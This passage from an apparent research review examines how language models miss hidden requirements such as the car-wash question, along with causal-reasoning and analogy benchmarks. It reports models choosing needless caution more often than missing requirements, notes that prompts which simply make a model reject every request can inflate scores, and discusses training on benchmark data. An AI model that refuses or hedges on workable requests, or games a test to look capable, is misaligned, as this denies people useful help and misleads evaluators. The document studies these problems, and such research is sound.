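Requirements that something be present were the hardest kind for 12 of the 14 models. Scores on them ranged from 29.4 per cent for Llama 4 Scout to 91.1 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with GPT-5.4 at 60.6 per cent. These requirements may be harder because people often write about closed shops and heavy sofas, but almost never write that a car has to be at the car wash. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

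Models were also more accurate when the misleading detail was weaker. For 19 scenarios, the researchers wrote versions with a strong, medium and weak misleading detail, for example a car wash 50 metres, a ten-minute walk or two miles away. Average accuracy was 70.0 per cent with the strong detail, 76.1 per cent with the medium one and 84.3 per cent with the weak one. This agrees with the distance sweeps, but here the models could write full answers.

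The test also contained 141 prompts from which the researchers had removed the requirement. In one, the user only wants to pick up a gift card from the car wash, so walking is fine. The average score on these prompts was 73.9 per cent, compared with 84.2 per cent on the prompts with a requirement. Some models apparently recommended driving whether or not the car needed to be there.

But this comparison is unreliable. The two versions differed in length by about ten words on average, so something other than the requirement may have changed the answer. The grading was also a problem because another language model marked the answers, and its instructions described the requirement. In a separate check, Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a description of the original requirement and had it mark answers to questions that no longer had that requirement. It marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong, but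 made no mistakes when it wasn't given the description.

### When caution looks like understanding

The researchers therefore wrote 100 minimal pairs. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" replaces an object far too heavy to carry with one that is easy to carry. They kept a pair only if at least four out of five human raters agreed on the best choice in each version, and that choice reversed between the versions. Ten models then chose between two options, seven times for each version.

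In each pair, one option respects the requirement, such as driving to the car wash. Call this the cautious choice. Let pA be the rate at which a model makes the cautious choice when the requirement applies, and pR the rate after the requirement has gone. Selectivity is the difference:

S = pA − pR

Claude Opus 4.6 had a pA of 1.00 and a pR of 0.18, so its selectivity was 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82. It would have scored perfectly on a test that contained only questions with a requirement, but it also made the cautious choice in 18 per cent of its answers when caution was unnecessary. The human raters had a pA of 0.965 and a pR of 0.098, so their selectivity was 0.867.

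A model that recommended driving every time would also get a perfect score on the ordinary test. Its pA and pR would both be 1, so its selectivity would be zero. It would be right about the car wash only because it always gave the same answer, much as GPT-3 was right about the bleach when it predicted harm from every drink.

The table shows six of the ten models:

| | pA | pR | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
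| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.964 | 0.121 | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.993 | 0.167 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 |

All ten models were needlessly cautious more often than they missed a requirement. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first by pA but fourth by selectivity. The four best models were not clearly different from the human raters, given the margins of error, but GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Scout were clearly worse. The human figure is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers used the same ratings to decide which pairs to keep.

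Selectivity gives both kinds of error the same weight, although their consequences differ. Someone who drives 50 metres to buy a gift card wastes a little fuel, while someone who walks to the car wash to have their car cleaned has to go back for it. Selectivity is useful for testing whether an answer depends on the deciding fact, but it doesn't measure how harmful the advice would be.

Some models still made the car-wash kind of error. When the requirement was that an object be present, the average pA was 0.73, compared with 0.92 to 1.00 for the other kinds. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro never missed such a requirement. GPT-5.4 met it in only 47 per cent of its answers, although it never missed a requirement of any other kind.

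Stating the requirement helped the models that had overlooked it. Llama 4 Scout made the correct choice 16 percentage points more often when the prompt mentioned that the couch was too heavy to carry than when it mentioned the colour of the couch's cover. Stating the requirement made little difference for the models that already noticed nearly every requirement.

### Salience bias

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) use the term salience bias for a model's tendency to rely on prominent details, especially numbers, and overlook what a task requires. They tested 12 models on 1,145 requests for plans or calculations that could not work. In one, a worker has to carry 300 kilograms of sand in a funnel that is open at the bottom. The request gives the worker's step length, the maximum load and the price per trip, then asks how many trips are needed. A good response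 would point out that the sand would run out of the funnel.

Claude Opus 4.7 did best, recognising the problem and declining to carry out the plan in 54.8 per cent of cases. GPT-5.5 scored 45.5 per cent, and eight of the 12 models scored below 30 per cent. These figures do not estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers revised the requests to make them harder and kept those that led models to fail. The models used for this selection included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

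The models did worse when a request contained more numbers. This fits the idea that prominent details compete with the requirement, though requests with many numbers may also be harder for other reasons.

Sometimes a model identified the problem and still produced the plan. Wu and colleagues took these cases from four models and asked only about the physical fact, without the sand, prices or schedule. The models answered correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. The researchers conclude that the misleading request suppresses knowledge the models have.

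The evidence supports this only for the cases the researchers tested, in which the model had already noticed the problem and so had some of the relevant knowledge. They did not repeat the check for responses that never mentioned the problem, which were much more common in some models. DeepSeek R1 never mentioned the problem in 59.7 per cent of its responses, and noticed it early but complied anyway in 16.1 per cent. It may have lacked the relevant facts in some of the responses that never mentioned the problem.

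DeepSeek V4 Pro scored only 14.4 per cent on this test, although it had the highest selectivity on the minimal pairs. A model can do well on the pairs and still do poorly here because the pairs always include a workable option, which the model only has to pick. The request about the funnel includes no such option, so the model has to reject the user's plan without being prompted to.

### Prompts that help

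If the model has the relevant fact but fails to use it, a better prompt might fix the error. Jo tried several additions to the car-wash question on Claude Sonnet 4.5. One assigned the model the role of an expert adviser, and another supplied facts about the user, including that her car was parked in the driveway. A third, known as STAR, was an instruction to write down the situation, task, action and result, in that order.

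| Added to the question | Runs that recommended driving |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 20 |
| Role | 0 of 20 |
| Role and user facts | 6 of 20 |
| Role and STAR | 17 of 20 |
| Role, STAR and user facts | 19 of 20 |
| All of these and further background notes | 20 of 20 |

The user facts included the car's location, but the model still usually recommended walking. STAR added no facts but worked much better. The model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct STAR runs, and as getting the person there in the three wrong ones. Mentioning the car in the task description makes "drive" a more likely conclusion.

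Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, repeated the test on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the same short prompt, the model recommended driving in all 100 runs. When the STAR instructions were part of a prompt of more than 60 lines, taken from an interview-coaching program, it recommended driving in 0 of 20 runs with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. Jo did not test this model without STAR, so it is unclear how much the instructions contributed to the perfect score.

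Jo blames instructions in the longer prompt such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before working through the steps. In one separate trial, the model began with the wrong answer, "Short answer: Walk", then went through the steps and noted that you have to drive the car there.

Answering before reasoning is a plausible explanation for the failures, but the experiment did not isolate its effect. The longer prompt also cast the model as a job candidate and asked it to keep most answers to 30 to 60 words. In the 20 runs that all failed, no response mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. If the model had only answered too early and then reasoned properly, at least some responses should have mentioned it. The model may have left out most of the reasoning steps to keep its answer short. A test that changed only the instruction about order could separate these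 explanations.

Wu and colleagues also found large gains from prompting models to check first whether the tools and conditions in a request could do the job. This raised the success rate from 25.9 to 57.4 per cent for GLM-5.1 and from 13.4 to 42.5 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Requiring a one-sentence verdict on feasibility before anything else helped less, raising the rates to 43.8 and 32.1 per cent respectively. But every request in the test was impossible, so a prompt that made a model reject all requests would have scored 100 per cent.

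### What happens to the gains under paired scoring

Minimal pairs can reveal this kind of false improvement, because a prompt that only makes a model more cautious raises both pA and pR. Li and colleagues used three different prompts to ask four models to think step by step, list the conditions necessary for the goal, or break the goal into steps.

Only one of the 12 combinations gave an improvement that was unlikely to be due to chance. Breaking the goal into steps raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.041. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions raised its pA by 0.004 and its pR by 0.049, so its selectivity fell by about 0.04. GPT-5.4 had plenty of room to improve on questions about the presence of an object, but the prompt hardly helped.

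A fourth prompt told the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable. DeepSeek R1's pR rose by 0.31, and its selectivity dropped from 0.84 to about 0.53. Its pA barely changed, so a test without the second half of each pair would have missed this drop.

On the earlier 500-prompt test, the instruction to list conditions had seemed to work. The share of prompts that GPT-5.4 answered correctly in all ten runs rose from 65.8 to 74.8 per cent. For Llama 4 Scout it rose from 51.2 to 57.8 per cent, but its score on questions with a hidden requirement, which the instruction was meant to help with, fell from 66.9 to 57.0 per cent. GPT-5.4 improved on questions both with and without a requirement, so greater caution cannot explain its gain. Li and colleagues say the two tests differ in too many ways to identify why their results conflict.

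The answer format may be one reason. In the test with minimal pairs, the models had to give their choice on the first line, so a model that does no hidden reasoning would choose before listing any conditions, which is the order that Jo considers harmful. The results show that these prompts are unreliable in that format, but do not rule out a benefit when a model can write the list first.

### Is the question ambiguous?

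IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think it* reports that some people on social media called the question unclear. The user never says where the car is. If it is already at the car wash, walking is the right answer.

But someone whose car was already at the car wash would be unlikely to ask whether to drive. *The Car Wash Test*, by thinkingaides, makes a similar point using the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation. If a speaker mentions nothing unusual, the listener should assume the ordinary case, in which the speaker has the car and it works. The models also mostly cite distance and fuel, which have nothing to do with the car already being there. One exception in Wunderlich's test is Claude Opus 4.5, which advised walking there and then driving the car through the wash.

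The survey partly supports the objection, since more than a quarter of the people chose to walk. Ambiguity is a much weaker explanation for the results on the minimal pairs, because Li and colleagues excluded any question on which the raters did not largely agree. GPT-5.4 still missed more than half of the requirements about presence.

### Does a reasoning mode solve it?

In the IBM article, the company's scientist Chris Hay says that the models that fail are usually small or have their reasoning mode switched off. The closest comparison in Wunderlich's test supports him. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 chose to drive in eight out of ten runs, and the version without reasoning never did. But two other reasoning models did poorly. Kimi K2 Thinking chose to drive in only two runs out of ten, and Sonar Reasoning Pro in none. Size doesn't reliably predict success either. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite,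 a small model, was right every time, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only four times. Flash Lite may have noticed the requirement or may just tend to recommend driving, and its answers to the car-wash question alone don't show which.

Reasoning can lead a model away from the right answer. *The Carwash Test, Part II*, by chorrocks, describes an April 2026 response in which DeepSeek R1's written reasoning reached the correct answer, "drive", but the model then treated the question as a riddle and answered "walk". This is only one response, but it resembles the errors on altered riddles, where models answered as if there were a trick when there was none.

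Reasoning modes therefore help some models but do not guarantee a correct answer. Li and colleagues used each model's default reasoning setting and did not compare different amounts of reasoning on the same pairs, so it is still unclear how much reasoning improves selectivity.

The original question has also become less useful as a test. Marina Danilevsky, another scientist quoted by IBM, says such viral examples no longer work because "It's been learned." In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, six models all chose to drive, and Sonar Pro referred to the "car wash test" by name. It may have found discussion of the test through a web search. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, the models still disagreed on a slightly reworded version. Grok, Sonnet and Kimi favoured walking, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini favoured driving.

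Five models were answering the viral question correctly every time within four days of the original post, so these early successes are unlikely to come from having seen the question before. A correct answer from any model trained since then is much weaker evidence that the model noticed the hidden requirement. A better test would use a different object that has to be at the destination, and would include a version in which the object can stay at home.

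## Tests of reasoning about cause and effect, in models and in people

The car-wash question showed that a model can have a causal fact but fail to use it. Researchers have also tested whether models can work out causes and effects that they were not given in any text, and some have asked people the same questions.

### Three abilities

The simplest ability is recalling a causal fact. The question "Does altitude affect temperature, or does temperature affect altitude?" tests recall, because many texts contain the answer.

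A harder task is to infer causes from correlations. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, built a test of this, Corr2Cause. In a typical item, A, B and C are the only variables, A and B each correlate with C, and A is independent of B. The model has to decide whether it follows that A directly causes C. It does, because A and B would correlate if C caused both of them or if one affected the other through C. The only possibility left is that A and B both cause C, much as flu and pollen both cause sneezing but are unrelated to each other. Knowledge of the world doesn't help, since the variables are only letters.

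You may also need to predict the effect of an intervention. Suppose half the pupils in a school are strong and half are weak. With tutoring, 90 per cent of the strong pupils and 50 per cent of the weak ones pass an exam. Without it, 80 per cent and 30 per cent pass. The school tutors a fifth of the strong pupils and four fifths of the weak ones. Would tutoring everyone raise the pass rate?

The tutored pupils pass less often than the others (58 per cent against 70), so someone who looks only at the correlation would say no. But most tutored pupils were weak to begin with. To find the effect of tutoring, you keep the mix of pupils the same and change only the tutoring:

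P(pass | do(tutor everyone)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

P(pass | do(tutor no one)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55

Tutoring therefore helps pupils. A model could do the calculation correctly without any information about schools, and having learned that tutoring helps would not guarantee a correct calculation.

### Known causes and effects

Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues (2023) reported in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* that models performed strongly on known pairs of causes and effects. Gendron, Bao and colleagues likewise write in *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* that models do well on commonsense questions about causes but have mixed results in discovering causal structure.

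Jin and colleagues object that such tests treat a model as a store of knowledge, so the score depends on what its training text covered. That is a fair criticism when the tests are used as evidence of reasoning. Recall is still useful, because most everyday questions about causes are about facts that someone has written down.

Chi and colleagues (2024) tried to make it harder for models to answer from memory by basing their test, CausalProbe-2024, on recent texts that the models were less likely to have seen. A model trained in 2026 may have seen those texts.

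### From correlation to causation

Corr2Cause has 207,972 items with two to six variables. A small change in an item can reverse the answer. If A is independent of B only "given C", meaning that knowing A doesn't help you predict B once you know C, then A may cause C, which causes B. But B may instead cause C, which causes A, or C may cause both, so it no longer follows that A directly causes C.

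Jin and colleagues tested 17 models from 2023 or earlier. About 85 per cent of the hypotheses in the test do not follow from the correlations, so a program that rejected every hypothesis would be right 85 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of accepted hypotheses that are valid) with recall (the share of valid hypotheses that the model accepts):

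F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-4 had a precision of 20.9 per cent and a recall of 47.7 per cent, giving it an F1 score of 29.1. Guessing by coin toss would score about 20. The best model, a small one trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, scored 33.4.

Training on the task seemed to solve the problem. The researchers then reworded the hypotheses, or renamed the variables so that A, B and C became Z, Y and X. Neither change affects the logic, but scores collapsed:

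| Model after training on Corr2Cause | F1 on original items | F1 after rewording | F1 after renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large MNLI | 95 | 55 | 68 |
| GPT2-Large | 94 | 56 | 32 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 93 | 52 | 49 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 86 | 65 | 47 |

The trained models had learned spurious correlations between the wording and the answers. Training them on more than 200,000 examples in one rigid format may have encouraged this, as the narrow training on letter strings probably did.

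Much of the original difficulty seems to come from lacking a procedure. *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation* (Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues, 2024) splits each item into questions that follow the PC algorithm, a standard method of causal discovery. The method starts by linking every pair of variables and removes the link between any two that are independent, either outright or given other variables. It then points arrows towards common effects and works out which other directions are consistent with the correlations. All five models tested did better when given these steps than when left to find them, and the gains held when the questions were reworded or the variables renamed.

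*Structured Thinking Matters* (2025) still describes existing models as overwhelmingly unable to infer causation from correlation, but it bases this claim on the 2023 scores, which predate reasoning models.

### High scores on CLadder

CLadder, released in 2023, tests formal reasoning at all three of Pearl's levels. According to *Causality for Large Language Models* (2024), it has 10,112 yes/no questions. For each question, a program chooses a causal structure and some probabilities, turns them into a short text and calculates the answer. The program can also produce new questions, which should prevent models from memorizing the answers.

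In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) used this program to generate 9,866 new questions. Early models had scored slightly above chance, but current reasoning models regularly scored above 90 per cent. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that models had largely learned to reason formally about causes.

Clarke and colleagues dispute this because the program leaves patterns in its questions. Many questions about interventions give the probability of an outcome without a treatment, then with it, and ask whether the treatment makes the outcome more likely. Comparing those two numbers nearly always gives the right answer, even when a question contains as many as seven numbers, though it would fail in the tutoring example.

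To test how well such patterns predict the answers, the researchers trained a random forest, a simple program that combines many decision trees, on surface features of the questions. It got 87 per cent right. They also tested four language models that had probably not been trained on CLadder, which scored between 52 and 64 per cent. After training on 2,000 CLadder questions, all four exceeded 80 per cent, and after 16,000 they exceeded 94 per cent. Copies of CLadder are widespread online, so many commercial models may also have been trained on it.

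When the next experiments removed the description of the causal structure and background conditions from the questions, the scores of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. This mainly exposes a weakness in the test. If you know only that an outcome is more common with a treatment than without it, "yes" is a reasonable guess when someone asks whether the treatment helps.

The researchers also removed the first probability, the second probability or all of them. The models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance, although Clarke and colleagues say that a model doing formal causal reasoning should have dropped to 50 per cent. That is too strict when only one number is missing. If two numbers are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and you see only one, you can guess that it is the larger whenever it is above a half, and you will be right 75 per cent of the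 time. This can't explain the models' success when all the numbers were gone, so there they must have used something else in the question, such as common sense about the variables or a pattern left by the program.

The clearest sign that GPT-5.2's answers depend on wording comes from individual questions that the researchers asked it a hundred times each. The model answered one question correctly every time, but almost never did after the researchers changed "hard-working" to "working". It answered a nearly identical question correctly in only 8 per cent of runs. Random variation between runs cannot explain differences this large.

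On CounterBench, a separate, similarly phrased test of counterfactual reasoning, the leading models scored between 48.6 and 52.2 per cent, no better than guessing. Clarke and colleagues conclude that skill on CLadder does not carry over. But their random forest, trained only on surface features, scored 79.1 per cent on CounterBench. If the language models had relied on the same features, they should have done well too. Giving people a sample of CounterBench would help show whether its wording or format causes some of the models' errors.

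A high score on CLadder is therefore weak evidence of causal reasoning. The experiments do not show that recent models lack this ability, because a model that can reason about cause and effect may still use a shortcut when one is available.

### When models must calculate the effect

In *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, Chen, Chen and Lu (2026) used a harder test called CaLM, which asks for the size of an effect to four decimal places. OpenAI's o3 got 55.4 per cent right, a 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 got 57.0 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 44.8 per cent. A much smaller model, with 14 billion parameters, got 93.5 per cent after the researchers trained it on similar questions. Two versions trained by reinforcement learning still averaged 85.7 per cent on reworded questions, and held up far better than the models trained on Corr2Cause.

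Some of the gap between the large models and the trained one may come from errors in the answer key. o3 got 84 per cent of the questions about average effects right, but only 30 per cent of those about how things would have gone for a particular group. In an example of the second type from Chen and colleagues, the probability of high "appearance" is 0.4358 when traffic congestion is low and 0.0511 when it is high. The question asks whether, in cases of low congestion, high congestion would have made a high appearance more likely. The official answer is "yes", with an effect of 0.3847, but the right answer is "no" because the probability would have fallen.

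A reworded version of the same item asks whether the probability would be reduced, and the correct answer to that version is "yes". If other items contain the same mistake, models that reason correctly lose marks, while a model trained on them learns the expected answer.

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) objects more broadly that tests such as CLadder supply all the information a model needs, so they measure only whether it can carry out the inference. In real decisions, you first have to judge whether the evidence supports any causal conclusion. Chen and colleagues tested part of this judgement by removing necessary facts from their questions. One variant of their trained model gave the right response 89.1 per cent of the time, but the prompt specified what to write if information was missing.

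### Whether reading about causes helps

A model could get causes wrong because of how texts describe them. Joshi and colleagues (2024) report in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* that models tend to assume that the first of two things mentioned in a text caused the second. Writers often mention the cause first, but they can also write "The lights went out because lightning struck the power line." A model that relied on order would conclude that the outage caused the lightning. The link between order and cause is another spurious correlation, and more text that mentions causes first would reinforce it.

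In *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025) tested whether seeing a causal sentence in training helps a model understand it. They compared conclusions from medical abstracts in the Pile, a public collection of training text, with conclusions published after the models were trained. Each model had to decide whether a sentence described direct causation, causation with some uncertainty, a correlation or no relationship.

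The six models trained on the Pile did equally badly on old and new sentences, with differences of less than 1.5 percentage points. Most scored close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. When asked to choose between an original sentence and its paraphrases, the models chose the original 24.8 per cent of the time, again no better than chance.

The results do not support the broad conclusion by Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues that the models lack a structured representation of causes and that more exposure would not help. The models were small and old, with at most 12 billion parameters, and a model that can't do the task at all would show no benefit from having seen the sentences. The researchers acknowledge that reliable memorization takes a hundred or more repetitions. They also cannot tell whether the models failed to learn the causal patterns or learned them but failed to use them.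 In addition, the task concerns how a sentence expresses a relationship, which someone can misjudge even when they know what causes what.

The researchers also found that models gave mostly the same wrong answer to all the paraphrases for 60 to 75 per cent of the questions, depending on the model. They suggest that these questions may be inherently ambiguous, and found that many contained hedges such as "may influence" or had several clauses.

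That is possible, but a systematic failure would look the same, and so would a habit of favouring one label whatever the sentence says. Consistency across paraphrases rules out a random glitch, but it doesn't show whether the model or the question is at fault. To find out, you could ask several people to label the sentences without seeing the official answers. If they agree with one another and with the official answers, the model is wrong. If they disagree with one another, the question is probably ambiguous.

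### The soup on the table

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave people and models the same questions about everyday events. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the respondent has to say whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The expected answer is "colder", because the soup isn't on the stove, but both people and models often answered "warmer".

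The researchers wrote 433 prompts in 11 categories, covering changes in objects, movement and directions. Each prompt had a blank and two possible ways to fill it. In some, the missing word was the outcome, as with the soup. In others, it was part of the situation that led to the outcome. The researchers tested 142 people and 46 models, 42 of which had publicly available weights. (Their methods section mentions only 25 models.)

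People answered 71% of the questions correctly, compared with 90% for DeepSeek-R1 and 87% for GPT-5.2. Gemma 4 31B, the most accurate model with public weights, did about as well as people. The smaller Gemma 4 12B answered only 61% correctly, but its pattern of answers was the most like people's.

This similarity extended to details that should not matter. If Chicago or a painting is north of Ali and he turns around, it is still north of him. But people got 64 per cent of the questions about distant places right and 58 per cent of those about nearby objects, and Gemma 4 12B also did better on the distant ones. Across categories and types of prompt, the correlation between Gemma's preference for the right answer and people's accuracy was 0.89. In other tests the content mattered much more. For example, 79 per cent of people said that coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1 per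 cent said the same of stew.

People usually had the knowledge they needed. When told that the soup got colder after Ali turned on the stove, and asked where the soup was, they correctly chose the table. The models showed a similar difference. As with the car wash, a familiar pattern seems to have overridden an available fact.

Careless guessing doesn't explain the human errors well. Studdiford and Lupyan had a second group of people retry questions they had answered wrongly and justify their choices. People tended to repeat their mistakes and defend them. The researchers report that a wrong first answer made a wrong second one 3.84 times as likely. But they also say they repeated only questions people had got wrong, so it is unclear what they compared these with. They give the group's size as 70 in one place and 49 in another.

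A stronger objection is that the more than 99 per cent of people who give the "wrong" answer about stew may be answering a slightly different question. The instructions asked for the most likely words to fill the blank, and someone who mentions a stew and then a stove is probably describing a person heating stew. People seldom put coffee on a stove, so the same story is less natural with coffee. On this reading, people used what they know about cooking and conversation to fill in a step that the text left out. Their answer is still wrong if the text is read literally, but it isn't evidence that anyone thinks a stove can heat a table across the room.

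### Content and structure inside the models

Inconsistent answers alone do not show how a person or language model reached them. Either might have a sound causal model and sometimes fail to apply it. Researchers can investigate this in a language model by switching off selected parts of its reasoning, which nobody can do in a healthy person.

Studdiford and Lupyan studied attention heads (which they also call "neurons"), the components of a transformer that pass information from one part of the text to another. For each prompt, they wrote three versions that changed the structure and reversed the right answer, for example by replacing "north" with "south". Three more versions changed only the content, for example by replacing a painting with a mountain, and kept the same answer.

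They then ran the model on an altered prompt, recorded the activity of one head and copied it into that head while the model processed the original. To measure the effect, they compared the model's preference for the right answer before and after:

Δ = preference before the copy − preference after the copy

where "preference" is the model's raw score for the right answer minus its raw score for the wrong one. If copying from a prompt with "south" changed the preference a lot, the head carried information about structure. If copying from a prompt with a mountain changed it a lot, the head carried information about content. The researchers ranked the heads by the difference between the two effects. For some of the analyses they used an approximation that took less computing.

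Activity in the content-sensitive heads was a better predictor of which questions people would get right than activity in the structure-sensitive heads, even after the researchers accounted for how common the words were. They then removed selected heads by setting their output to zero. Removing even a few content-sensitive heads made Gemma 4 12B's answers much less like people's, while removing structure-sensitive heads had less effect than removing heads at random. Combined results from 15 models showed the same pattern.

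Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that these models resemble people because they match patterns. They also found attention heads that respond to structure, so they do not claim that the models lack abstract representations, but they think those heads contribute little to the resemblance.

The experiment gives good evidence that content influences the models' answers, but weaker support for the wider conclusion. Content-sensitive heads tend to sit in earlier layers, so later steps may depend on them. Removing them also reduced accuracy more than removing structure-sensitive heads did, possibly because a model that lacks information about whether the prompt mentions soup or a lamp cannot process the story. The researchers were also trying to explain differences in human accuracy that came partly from content, which gave heads that carry content an advantage.

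The researchers also did not examine the internal activity of the most accurate models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, which made fewer human-like mistakes. Studdiford and Lupyan suspect that such models still match patterns but have learned to form abstractions better suited to the task, which the experiments on weaker models cannot test.

### Does sensitivity to content rule out reasoning?

Many researchers take errors of this kind as a sign that language models do not really reason. A model that understood that turning around does not move anything should do equally well whether the thing to the north is a city or a painting. Studdiford and Lupyan reply that the same standard would lead to the "dubious conclusion" that people don't really reason either. They point to older experiments in which people applied a logical rule in one setting but failed to in another. People who can state the rule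 for even numbers sometimes judge 798 to be odd.

This is a good argument against treating a single content-dependent error as proof that a system cannot reason, and against comparing models with an idealised person who never makes such mistakes. Showing that models fall short of people requires human scores on the same questions, and here the best models scored higher than people did.

But similar errors do not prove that people and models use the same process. Their agreement across hundreds of prompts is hard to attribute to coincidence, but models learn from text that people wrote, so they could reproduce people's typical answers through a different process. Studdiford and Lupyan also accept that people can reflect, notice the mistake about the painting and correct it. The ability to do so reliably may matter more than whether the first answer came from a pattern.

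The two sides disagree partly about what "reasoning" means. If it means applying an abstract rule regardless of content, people often fail to reason about everyday events. But sensitivity to content can be an advantage if reasoning means reaching useful conclusions from what you know, because details that look irrelevant often matter. For example, if someone puts a pot on a table and turns on a stove, it is usually sensible to expect the pot to be on the stove soon. Relying on such expectations becomes a problem when an unusual detail decides the answer.

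The results on altered riddles limit the comparison with people, because the models on average did worse on the altered riddles, while people did worse on the genuine ones. Pattern matching could still explain both results, because people and models have all met many stories about heating food, but only the models in that study knew many of the riddles.

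## Tests on tasks built to be new

A published question can lose its value as a test within months, as the car-wash question did. Researchers can avoid this by inventing a new task and keeping it private. A model cannot have memorized the answer to a question that was first written after its training ended.

However, a question can be new even though its type is familiar. Tomorrow's sudoku is new to everyone, but it is easy for someone who has solved a thousand others. Developers can give a model the same advantage by training it on many similar tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a simple way to do this. A developer asks a model to invent and solve tasks of a certain type, checks the solutions automatically, trains the model on the successful reasoning, and repeats the process until there are millions of examples.

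The foundation runs a series of reasoning tests and believes that something like this happened to the first two, intentionally or not. Those two tests use puzzles made of coloured grids, which a model receives as grids of numbers. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". Those are the right colours for the numbers, but the prompt gave neither the colour code nor the name of the test. The model had therefore probably trained on many puzzles of this type, though not necessarily on the private ones.

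### Letter strings in a shuffled alphabet

One dispute about how language models handle new tasks centres on the letter puzzles that Melanie Mitchell uses as an example of understanding. If abcd becomes abce, for instance, ijkl should become ijkm. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave a large set of these puzzles to GPT-3 and 57 students. GPT-3 did better than the average student on most types of puzzle, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024). Webb, Holyoak and Lu concluded that the model had acquired an ability to reason by analogy without any training for the task.

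GPT-3 could have relied on how often the alphabet appears in its training data. Lewis and Mitchell therefore moved between 2 and 20 letters to new positions, or replaced the letters with symbols, and showed the new alphabet in the prompt. Suppose the new alphabet begins x y l k w b f z t n j. If "x y l k" becomes "x y l w", then "b f z t" should become "b f z n", because n now follows t. The ordinary alphabet would give "b f z u".

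On the simplest puzzles, people did about as well with the new alphabets as with the ordinary one, but the models did much worse with the new ones, especially with symbols. Averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75.4 per cent of these puzzles right, GPT-3 48.8 per cent and GPT-4 45.2 per cent. The gap was smaller on puzzles with added complications, such as reversing the order of the letters or inserting irrelevant ones. With three complications, people got 26.0 per cent right and GPT-4 got 19.5 per cent.

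### Was the problem counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that a shuffled alphabet tests more than analogy. A model must also work out each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and language models are known to count badly. Some of the puzzles in the dispute also skip a letter, so that "x y l k" becomes "x y l b".

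They tested this explanation with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It did about as well as people, while GPT-4 without code did significantly worse. The model wrote programs to find the letters' positions, though nobody told it to, and worked out the analogies without code. This is good evidence that GPT-4 could solve the analogies, and memorized answers cannot explain its success.

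But the two versions differed in more than the ability to count. GPT-4 without code was prompted to give only the answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning at length, which often helps by itself. The version with code also got another try whenever it declined to answer. A third test, with written reasoning but no code, would have shown how much of the improvement came from counting.

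Lewis and Mitchell also asked the models for the letter before or after a given one in each new alphabet, and they usually answered correctly. Finding the next letter in a list doesn't require counting, so trouble with counting is a weak explanation for failures on the simplest puzzles. Still, a puzzle requires several such steps, and a model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time would get five in a row right only about 77 per cent of the time.

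Interference from the ordinary alphabet might lead a model to answer "b f z u", but it doesn't fully explain the errors either. The models did worst on the symbols, which had no familiar order to interfere.

A different puzzle causes more trouble for the counting explanation. In defence of their original study, Webb and colleagues point out that it included a test they had designed from scratch, the digit matrices. A simple one looks like this:

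2 3 4
3 4 5
4 5 _

The answer is 6. In the original test the gap was always at the bottom right, so Lewis and Mitchell moved it to random positions. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0 to 47.7 per cent, while people's rose from 71.5 to 77.1 per cent. In a separate check, GPT-4 correctly located the gap in all nine cases, so it had not misunderstood the format. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected its score.

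A likely reason is that when the gap comes last, the answer is the next piece of text, which is what a language model learns to predict. If so, the digit matrices were new in content but had a format that suited the model.

Webb and colleagues were right that the shuffled alphabets underestimated GPT-4's ability to reason by analogy, but their explanation does not account for the results on the digit matrices. Lewis and Mitchell's main claim still holds for the models they tested. When these models had to answer immediately, small changes that people handled well caused large drops in accuracy. Lewis and Mitchell did not test reasoning models or prompts that asked for written steps.

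### Languages drawn at random

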